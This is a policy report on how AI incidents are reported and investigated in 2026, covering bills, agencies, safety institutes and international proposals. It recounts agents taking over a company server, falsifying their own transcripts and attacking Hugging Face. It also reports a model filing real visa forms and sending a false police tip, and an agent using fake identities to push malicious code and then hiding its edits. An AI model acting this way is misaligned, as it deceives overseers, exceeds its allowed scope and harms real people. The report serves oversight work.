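| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Commerce may order a private assessment of the largest developers | Homeland Security may investigate, but is also the regulator |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to those responsible for it | No provision | No provision |
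| Specify which data developers must preserve | Records of audits and assessments, but not agents' logs | Weights and telemetry, after an emergency order |
| Try out safe harbors for candid, early reports | None for developers | None, though voluntary disclosure of a violation may reduce a fine |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Verifiers recommend repairs and judge the response; Congress receives an anonymous yearly summary | Homeland Security checks compliance with its own orders |

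The third recommendation would change the most. It would require an outside investigation once an event passed a legal threshold, whether or not the company wanted one, so METR would not have had to negotiate for one. Including near misses makes the threshold harder to set, because developers have far more near misses than disasters and no investigator could examine them all. The threshold could depend on how close the event came to serious harm. An agent that got onto the internet and did nothing might then need only a report, while agents that had taken over a company's internal server might justify an inquiry.

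The recommendation about tracing agents has less of a parallel in aviation, where investigators normally know whose aircraft has crashed. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI took four days to conclude that the agents were probably its own. If it had then stayed silent, an investigator might not have known which company to question.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and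 said its systems were never compromised.

In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

This delay shows a weakness in reporting deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour deadline would start when the developer learned enough to believe that an incident had occurred. A company that monitored its models poorly could report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. An investigator would ask why nobody had noticed sooner, as the NTSB did when it found that Uber rarely reviewed the videos of its test drivers.

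The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures within days, telling AI companies to report incidents at once and repair any damage quickly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael's department uses advanced AI, so it has its own interest in how such reports describe the technology. Beyer and her colleagues had wanted to keep a computer safety board away from the military for a similar reason.

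The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

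Under this definition, the takeover of OpenAI's server was a control incident several days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's visa applications probably qualify too, since the model's task was confined to a practice form. The federal definition does not require a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage, so it is much better than California's at identifying early warnings.

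The agencies exclude cases in which an adversary directed the agent, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page. Hoefer considers this distinction important because a model that follows an attacker's instructions has failed in a different way from one that crosses a boundary unprompted. That is true, but a company may not know which happened until it has studied the logs. It would be safer to preserve the evidence before classifying the incident.

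Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. They should then reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The steps on logs and restarting apply directly to what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents falsified some of their own transcripts and the company resumed its tests after repairs that did not keep the agents from communicating.

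Companies can ignore the practices, and those that follow them will investigate themselves. The agencies created channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the government, which may help officials notice when several companies have the same problem, but nobody gained the power to check whether a company's account was complete.

### Inquiries with legal powers

The officials who could compel OpenAI to hand over evidence were mostly looking for violations of the law. By early November, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries into the incident, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). A Senate subcommittee had also opened one. California's attorney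 general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, leads the Senate inquiry as chairman of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management. In early September he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to provide by October 1 internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report and of giving the outside investigators too little information. He wrote that they had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath." OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

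Hawley's request covers much of what METR had agreed not to examine. If OpenAI answered it fully, the subcommittee could learn why staff let the test continue on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7. The senators would decide whether to make this public, and they might publish only what suits their case. Hawley is hardly a neutral investigator, because he called the company's conduct "reckless" when he opened the inquiry.

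The attorneys general have stronger legal tools, but different goals. A prosecutor can stop once there is enough evidence to prove that a company broke a particular law. If the company settles, the case may end before anyone publishes the evidence. A state inquiry into a data breach might establish exactly what information the agents took without examining how training shaped their behavior.

These inquiries also overlap, so several offices may ask OpenAI for the same records and question the same employees. None of them has the priority that US law gives the NTSB over other federal agencies after an air accident. A company in this position has good reason to send each answer through its lawyers.

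### Candor and blame

An honest incident report may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it, and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer argues that these details could help prevent another incident, but could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

Employees advised on June 27 that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. A safety investigator would want them to explain what they had seen, what they had misunderstood, and whether they had felt free to interrupt an expensive experiment. If they expect a prosecutor to read the answers, their lawyers will tell them to say very little. The investigator may then learn that somebody made a bad decision but not why it seemed reasonable, and another company could make the same mistake.

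The FRONTIER Act could make this problem worse, because state attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports from the same developers they could sue for breaking the reporting rules. The bill makes the reporting channel confidential and limits access to people who need the information, but it does not stop those people from using it. It explicitly grants immunity from lawsuits only to the verifiers.

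Moran had proposed somewhat more protection in June. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require designated developers to report certain dangerous behaviors and security failures to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and a company would not give up its legal protections by filing one. The Secretary could still use the reports to enforce the law. The bill would thus give companies some protection from publicity and private lawsuits, whereas NASA's reporting system for pilots mainly protects people from punishment by the FAA.

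*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes both safe harbors against liability from taking part in a reporting system and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Combining them makes sense because, without sanctions, a company could file a vague report and still be protected. If it faced sanctions without a safe harbor, it would have an incentive to write down as little as possible.

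Employees have a separate reason to keep quiet, which is the fear of being fired, and a safe harbor for the company would not remove it. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but the bill has no protection against dismissal.

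Nguyen and her colleagues make nearly the opposite argument about blame. They think investigators have been too ready to attribute the incident to "rogue" or "misaligned" agents. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions about its goals and limits, and that an inquiry that begins with the model's behavior risks "building the company's defense for it." They prefer the term "AI model hazards," meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held responsible.

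They support this with a 64-day timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, that begins with the first warning signs on May 26 and continues well after the attack. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its models were involved, but did not shut down the research models until July 23. It stopped training and running them on July 25, and on July 29 it found one last version still active. OpenAI had also deliberately loosened its rules for certain workloads. These are management decisions, and asking who made them does not require a theory of how language models reason.

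The criticism applies fairly well to METR and Redwood's inquiry, which the agreement confined to the agents and the test. Someone who read only the outside report would learn a lot about why the agents sought the scoring program, but very little about why OpenAI had restarted the test. These limits protected the company, although the investigators did not choose them for that purpose.

Even so, Nguyen and her colleagues go too far in calling the model's behavior a distraction. The agents' motive affects which repairs would work. If training rewarded the agents for using message boards, someone at OpenAI chose that training or failed to check it, and investigators can uncover that decision only by studying the model. In the Tempe inquiry, the NTSB studied both the car's software and Uber's management.

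Their argument is stronger as a warning about safe harbors. A broad safe harbor could let a company admit fault to the safety investigator and then keep both the admission and the evidence for it out of court. Legislators could protect only employees' statements to the investigator and the investigator's conclusions, and leave transcripts, emails and internal alerts available to prosecutors and victims. OpenAI's staff could then explain the June 27 decision without their explanation being used as evidence in court, and California's attorney general could still subpoena the alert the staff received that day.

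## AI safety institutes and international proposals, 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors can demand a developer's records, but most probably have nobody who can run an advanced AI model and work out why it misbehaved. AI safety institutes are government bodies that have this expertise and test the most capable models, often before release, so they are obvious candidates to investigate AI incidents. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 10 other countries that have since created similar institutes, often with British help.

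### What three of the institutes can do

The US Department of Commerce created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 to replace an earlier safety institute. In the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for testing general-purpose models and enforcing the AI Act.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A research organization within a government department | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |
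| Access to models | Depends on developers' goodwill | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can evaluate a model itself in some circumstances |
| Power to compel evidence | None | None under those agreements | Can demand documents, and the Commission can impose fines |
| Part in a 2026 incident | One happened in its own tests | Its parent agency helped write voluntary guidance afterward | The Commission received an incident report from OpenAI |

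The AI Office has the best legal tools of the three. But it also enforces the law, so it might have to judge whether it had overlooked a warning in a developer's earlier report.

CAISI has no such enforcement role, so companies might talk to it more freely. But its staff were not among the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Neither of the July 2026 House bills would make CAISI an independent investigator.

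### The incident in the UK institute's own tests

Among the institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute has the most experience of an incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organizations in late July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. To see what the models could do at their best, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

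In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. One agent also left instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI's agents had used their message boards similarly.

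The institute's security team noticed the misbehavior on the morning of July 28, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had let their test continue after a comparable alert on June 27. However, the UK agents had been misbehaving since July 25, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

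The institute was fairly open about its own part. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. That mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough." The law firm Pinsent Masons counts five possible contributing factors in the institute's 35-page technical report.

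An outside investigator would have asked who was supposed to reconsider the internet access, and why nobody did. The institute does not answer these questions in its public summary. It also describes the agents' conduct as exactly what it exists to uncover, which makes a failure of its own controls look like proof of its value. That claim has some merit, but the institute is not the right body to judge it.

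The institute said it intended to have METR, the small nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's agents, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope. The institute, itself a government body, turned to a nonprofit because no public agency was responsible for such reviews.

### Why the model did it

After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it was able to resume most of them, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs the tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, supported this work, so the institute had help from another agency but not from outside the government.

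Three weeks later the institute published a second inquiry, into the model itself. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that better security would limit the damage from such behavior but would not explain it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model again in a simulation of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it told the researchers that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

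Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an agent's attack on a real person as important evidence of misalignment, even if the agent first wrote that its target was simulated and may seem to have made an honest mistake. An investigator who had only the transcript could not have learned that the model gave a different answer under direct questioning.

METR and Redwood could not run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's internal model. The institute and Anthropic each analyzed the UK incident separately. Both had an interest in the answer, since the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model, but the public can at least compare their accounts, which is usually not possible.

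### The institute as an investigator of companies

The October inquiry is good evidence that a safety institute has the skills to investigate. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). Developers already let it use their models with some of the filters off, whereas METR and Redwood had to get such a version from OpenAI before they could analyze the evidence properly. The institute may also have tested the model before the incident, in which case it could compare the model's behavior in the tests and in the incident.

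The main difficulty is that all this depends on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access has been under threat. Narayan recounted several weeks of talks with the developers and the US government to keep early access to the most powerful models, including at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly. An institute that had just published a damaging report on an American company would have entered those talks in a weak position. METR's investigators admitted a similar concern when writing about OpenAI.

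The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a related problem that experts discussed at a closed meeting in London in December 2025. Safety institutes get early access because their relations with companies are not adversarial, and a power to punish those companies would undermine those relations. This is a good reason not to make an institute a regulator, but a weaker reason to deny it the right to obtain evidence. Boeing works with the NTSB even though the NTSB can subpoena it, and an institute with a legal right of access would have less to fear from offending a company.

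The institute is also part of a government that uses AI. By October 2026, two pilot programs had used advanced models to find and fix 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 British government departments, and Narayan announced an extension. If one of these models damaged a public service, the institute would have to examine a policy that its own ministers had promoted, a position the NTSB was also in before 1974.

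Testing creates a further conflict of interest. In October the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If that model later caused a serious incident, investigators would need to ask whether the institute's tests had missed the danger. The Cyber Safety Review Board dealt with conflicts by having members sit out certain cases. This would not work well for the institute as a whole, because the models most likely to need an investigation are the ones it tests.

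Parliament could solve the access problem, but not the others, by giving the institute legal powers. When a member asked about this in July 2025, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Regulation at the point of use would have missed both July 2026 incidents, which happened during testing.

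The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wanted a new regulator with the power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The proposed regulator could get the evidence, but it would have the same conflict of interest as the AI Office. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

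In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government must be able to find out quickly what went wrong when an agent causes serious harm, and that officials were planning a response with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. He was also considering changes to a cybersecurity bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organizations could identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the changes could also cover loss of control.

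These plans resemble Shaffer Shane's 2024 proposal, under which a ministry would respond to an incident first and look for root causes afterward. Narayan did not say who would establish the cause, what evidence they could demand or whether they would publish their findings. In the Cabinet Office release, Narayan urged the developers to investigate unexpected behavior themselves. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, so a duty to report might apply more easily to a water company that used an agent than to the developer that trained it.

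### Common tests and common definitions

The safety institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's name used to include "safety", but its members work mostly on how to test models. In one joint exercise, meant mainly to compare methods, Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and the UK institute led tests of cybersecurity. The members also measured how well AI models could judge the behavior of other agents. Such measurements would help incident investigators, since METR and Redwood relied on AI to read most of their transcripts and caught it making serious mistakes.

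The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, recommends that the network's members do more about incidents by helping to write common reporting standards and agreeing on how to share information across borders. It does not recommend that they investigate incidents, although a foreign institute could have given an outside opinion on the UK case. Annex 13 provides a precedent by allowing a country to delegate an air accident investigation to another state.

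These recommendations come from the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the law. It met in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious incidents in private. The experts included staff from safety institutes, AI companies and the OECD. The recommendations had notable support among participants but were not a consensus.

The group favored compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary reports of near misses, collected in national databases like the one India has announced. It also wanted shared international records so that officials could spot a pattern before harm spread. It left investigation to the companies, which would look for root causes in both the model's behavior and their own operations, and then report what they had corrected. That is the right scope for a safety investigation, but each company would still decide how closely to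 examine its own managers.

The participants also described an obstacle that any cross-border investigator would face. A developer knows how its model works, while the business that uses it sees the harm. Each can plausibly blame the other because their contracts often prevent them from sharing data. In the earlier example of the canceled scans, the hospital might be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or the software connecting the two. An investigator with a right to both sides' records could find out. The Future Society recommends clearer legal duties for each company and better documentation, which would make the records more useful but would not by themselves give anyone access to them.

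Countries must also agree on which events to compare. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, and a hazard as circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The UK institute's case would probably count only as a hazard, because the institute found no resulting harm. In 2025, the OECD published its work on a common reporting framework so that countries could describe such events in compatible ways. The Future Society wants international bodies to issue guidance on using it.

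If hospitals in two countries described a fault in the same terms, an investigator might realize that both had used the same model. But the OECD framework is for reporting and does not assign anyone to investigate. An investigator would also have no right to information a company left out of its report.

### From OpenAI's idea to the Security Council

In May 2026, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expressed support for a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the body would probably work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Governments might have used such a body to warn one another about an incident, but the published outline does not include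 investigating incidents.

OpenAI's founders went further in 2023, when they suggested an authority with inspection powers. A body led by one country would struggle to investigate that country's companies. In the Hugging Face case, Chinese members might have asked for transcripts showing how an advanced American model hacks, and the US government would probably have refused.

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a broader forum, open to every country. After months of consultations, it held its first session over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) highlights protecting children from AI as a recurring theme. It also says the forum's central difficulty is that including everyone makes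 it legitimate but makes agreement on substance harder. Governments meet again in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. They could use that session to support a reporting system or an investigator, but the Dialogue itself is for discussion and neither collects reports nor investigates incidents.

AI incidents received more direct attention on September 23, when France convened a UN Security Council meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that four speakers from outside government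 asked for action on incidents.

| Speaker | Request about reporting | Request that might help establish causes |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | None reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Ways for states to evaluate models and verify commitments |
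| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Compulsory sharing of complete agent traces |

Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, asked for traces, which would help an investigator more than the other requests. Outsiders could use an agent's complete trace, or transcript, to check a developer's account. But sharing full transcripts raises privacy and security problems, and somebody would have to check them against other records because agents can falsify them. None of the four asked for an independent body to do this checking, according to Xinhua's report of their remarks.

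The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, can explain incidents to governments. It described the Hugging Face attack in a brief published as the General Assembly opened. The panel's role is to assess existing research, so it could tell diplomats what OpenAI and METR had found but could not require OpenAI to explain why its staff had let the test continue.

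At the Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, insisted that such discussions must not turn into "global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation. His objection would probably apply to any international investigator with a right to enter American companies, but it might not apply to a shared definition of an AI incident or an agreement to warn other governments about one.

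### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

Before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, US and Chinese officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw some room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

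On September 25, the White House said that the United States and China would start a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel was still only planned on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

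This is the most concrete international commitment of the period, and it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent developed in China broke into an American power company, Chinese officials could quickly tell Washington that nobody had ordered an attack. The Americans would still have to decide whether to believe them. A transcript might settle the question, but neither government has announced any arrangement for sharing one or for letting the other's experts examine the model.

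### China's proposed organization and the UN's deadline

China also wants a permanent institution and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, offers a detailed design for it in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). The design is Huang's own and not the organization's charter.

Huang's version would set safety standards, run incident-reporting systems, check compliance and help poorer countries obtain AI technology. Because the treaty behind the International Atomic Energy Agency took many years to conclude, Huang would begin with a general agreement and add more demanding protocols as countries became willing to accept them. Such a protocol could create an investigator, but Huang does not propose this.

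Two of Huang's ideas could still be useful after an incident. One is a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility, which might have the staff and computers to rerun a model under the conditions in which it failed. The other is a system of inspections modelled on the nuclear agency's, in which inspectors visit sites and check designs, looking more closely where the risk is greater. Huang would exclude military AI, so investigating a failure in a weapon or an army's computer network would need a separate treaty.

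Huang also draws on ICAO, particularly its rule that states must give notice when they depart from its standards. This puts some pressure on states to comply, because other governments can see which ones have not. But Huang, like most who borrowed from ICAO in 2023, does not use Annex 13. A rule for AI modelled on that annex would let the developer's country take part in an investigation led by the country where the harm occurred.

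UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the shortest timetable, urging governments in November 2026 to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. He warned that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The call for oversight leaves open what governments would have to accept. An investigator would need the right to look for information that companies had not sent, which goes further than requiring them to report incidents.

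Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline. The year he set includes the Global Dialogue's May 2027 session, where countries could discuss a framework, but it leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty.

### An exchange designed by industry

By August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, had proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, mainly for security incidents. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the plan, which appeared a week after the alliance formed. Participating organizations would share what they had learned from failures, and might eventually publish some findings and advice on defense if it was safe to do so.

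In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN Development Programme official, compares the exchange with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. He once used that system after misunderstanding an air traffic controller and clipping restricted airspace. He trusted it because NASA neither regulates pilots nor employs them. The AI exchange has no equivalent of NASA, because its members would run it. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers," and the proposal mentions no international public institution.

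Accascina would let public institutions help define types of incident, design tests and distribute anonymized lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. He does not want the United Nations to take over the exchange. He thinks public institutions should join before the pilot phase ends, because by then the members will have settled most of the categories and procedures. He compares this with ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names. The US government began setting it up in 1998, and he thinks it did not gain international legitimacy until 2016.

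Accascina also worries that if the AI exchange shared its lessons only with members, other developers would repeat mistakes that the members already understood. NASA protects individual reports but opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. He argues that reports should stay confidential, that lessons should be public, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

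Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, noted that pilots have a reason to report promptly because doing so gives them limited immunity. He doubted that legislators would offer AI companies the same after the summer's incidents. Air traffic controllers can also see many errors directly, while outsiders often learn of an AI failure only when the company decides to tell them. Accascina agreed but replied that the exchange would at least provide a common record where none existed.

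That record would be useful for the failures that members chose to share. OpenAI could have used the exchange in June 2026 to warn other developers that its agents had turned a server into a message board. Some of them might then have checked their own systems before July. But OpenAI's staff had decided the discovery did not justify stopping the test. People who think an event is minor are unlikely to report it, and the exchange, as Accascina describes it, would have no investigators to find unreported events.

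## Why no government has created an AI incident investigator

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have created a public body that investigates AI incidents and is independent of both the developers and the regulators. A few bodies come close. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents, but it also enforces the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute has the skills to investigate, but no legal power over companies. The NTSB has investigative powers and is separate from the regulator, but it covers only transportation. The Cyber Safety Review Board worked on a subject closer to AI, until the Trump administration dismissed its members.

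China is harder to judge from outside. By 2024 it required AI companies to report some problems, and its officials may well investigate serious failures without announcing it. But a regulator's private inquiry would not be independent, and developers elsewhere could not learn from it.

The United Nations has not created an AI incident investigator either. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what the UN did on AI under António Guterres. The list includes the scientific panel, the Global Dialogue, a 2021 recommendation on ethics, and four initiatives on child safety, training, funding and the environment that Guterres announced in July 2026. None of these would investigate an incident.

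### The disaster boards that Congress did not create

People have also tried and failed to copy the NTSB in fields other than AI. Americans have been calling for a similar board for hurricanes, floods and wildfires for 20 years. Revkin's *When Will We Ever Learn?* traces the idea to two weather experts who proposed it in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina.

The case for a disaster board is much like the case for an AI investigator, because disaster agencies mostly review their own work. Craig Fugate, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) under President Obama, called its reviews "works of fiction" in 2019 (Harvey 2025, *Disaster experts call for an extreme weather safety board*). In *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board*, the meteorologist Mike Smith calls it an obvious conflict of interest that the National Weather Service keeps the statistics on the accuracy of its own forecasts.

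In October 2020, Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a National Disaster Safety Board. They introduced another in May 2021, which died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Disaster Learning and Life Saving Act of 2021* (2021). The House passed a version by Representative Katie Porter, a Democrat, in July 2022 as part of a package on wildfires and drought, but the Senate did not pass the package, according to Government Executive's *Porter reintroduces a bill that would form a natural disaster safety board* (2023). The sponsors reintroduced their bills in November 2023, and those also failed.

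The latest attempt followed the floods in central Texas that killed more than 100 people in July 2025. Representative Eric Sorensen, a Democrat and former television meteorologist, introduced the *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026) in March 2026. The proposed board could issue subpoenas and would publish its recommendations and whether each agency had carried them out. By June the bill had one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor but had not advanced, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026).

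Sorensen's bill already gives up a good deal of independence. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose agencies the board would investigate, would give the President a list of candidates for the board. The board would examine only federal bodies, although state and local officials make many of the decisions in a disaster. It would also close five years after the Senate confirmed its last member.

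Fugate told Harvey that he knew of no federal agency that would welcome a standing outside review, and that governors might not want a federal body investigating them. Revkin calls such a board an "accountability machine" and says politicians, communities and companies don't much like that. Both men want a board, so their account of its opponents' motives is partly guesswork. But it explains what happened better than any objection to the idea itself, since the bills had sponsors from both parties and support from dozens of organizations and experts, including former heads of FEMA under Obama and Trump. Porter's bill provided only $70 million for the first year.

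Congress has not created a board to investigate natural disasters either, even though hurricanes and floods kill many people in public view. Such a board would not need to learn how a secret AI model works, and nobody would worry that its reports might help China build one. The special difficulties of AI therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject, and Congress has copied the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) at least once. In 1990 it authorized the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents but did not begin work until 1998.

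### How the NTSB became independent

Congress formed the NTSB from an existing office. It had first told the Department of Commerce to investigate air accidents in 1926, and the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* notes that when the NTSB opened in April 1967, its first 185 employees came from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau.

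The Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966) already lists independence among the main issues at the hearings on the new Department of Transportation. Congress still put the NTSB inside the department, mainly so that a small agency would not need its own administrative services, but expected it to reach its findings independently.

The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) describes how the FAA and the White House put pressure on the National Transportation Safety Board. In October 1970 the FAA's two top officials asked the board to let the FAA rewrite accident reports before publication. They were unhappy with a report that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 midair collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. The White House then pressed the board's chairman to remove his executive director,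 a career civil servant, and installed a Republican senator's former aide, who had no background in aviation safety.

In March 1973, according to board members' letters (the committee says April), a Transportation Department official told the chairman that the board's Republican members could be "disciplined" if its annual report raised the question of its independence. The members' accounts differ on how serious the threat was. The chairman wrote that the official later told him to ignore it, and one member recalled a conversation in which the official had not used the word "disciplined". Several members insisted that nobody had influenced any accident report. The committee concluded that the appearance of independence mattered as much as actual independence, and that the board had to leave the department.

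The FAA was also giving Congress reasons to doubt that it would act on the board's advice. The board had recommended changes to the DC-10's cargo door, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, persuaded the FAA not to order them, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. The company instead sent airlines a bulletin recommending less fundamental changes, and eight months later several planes still had the old doors, Time reported. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. The committee based its argument for independence on political interference, so it is unclear how much the crash affected the vote.

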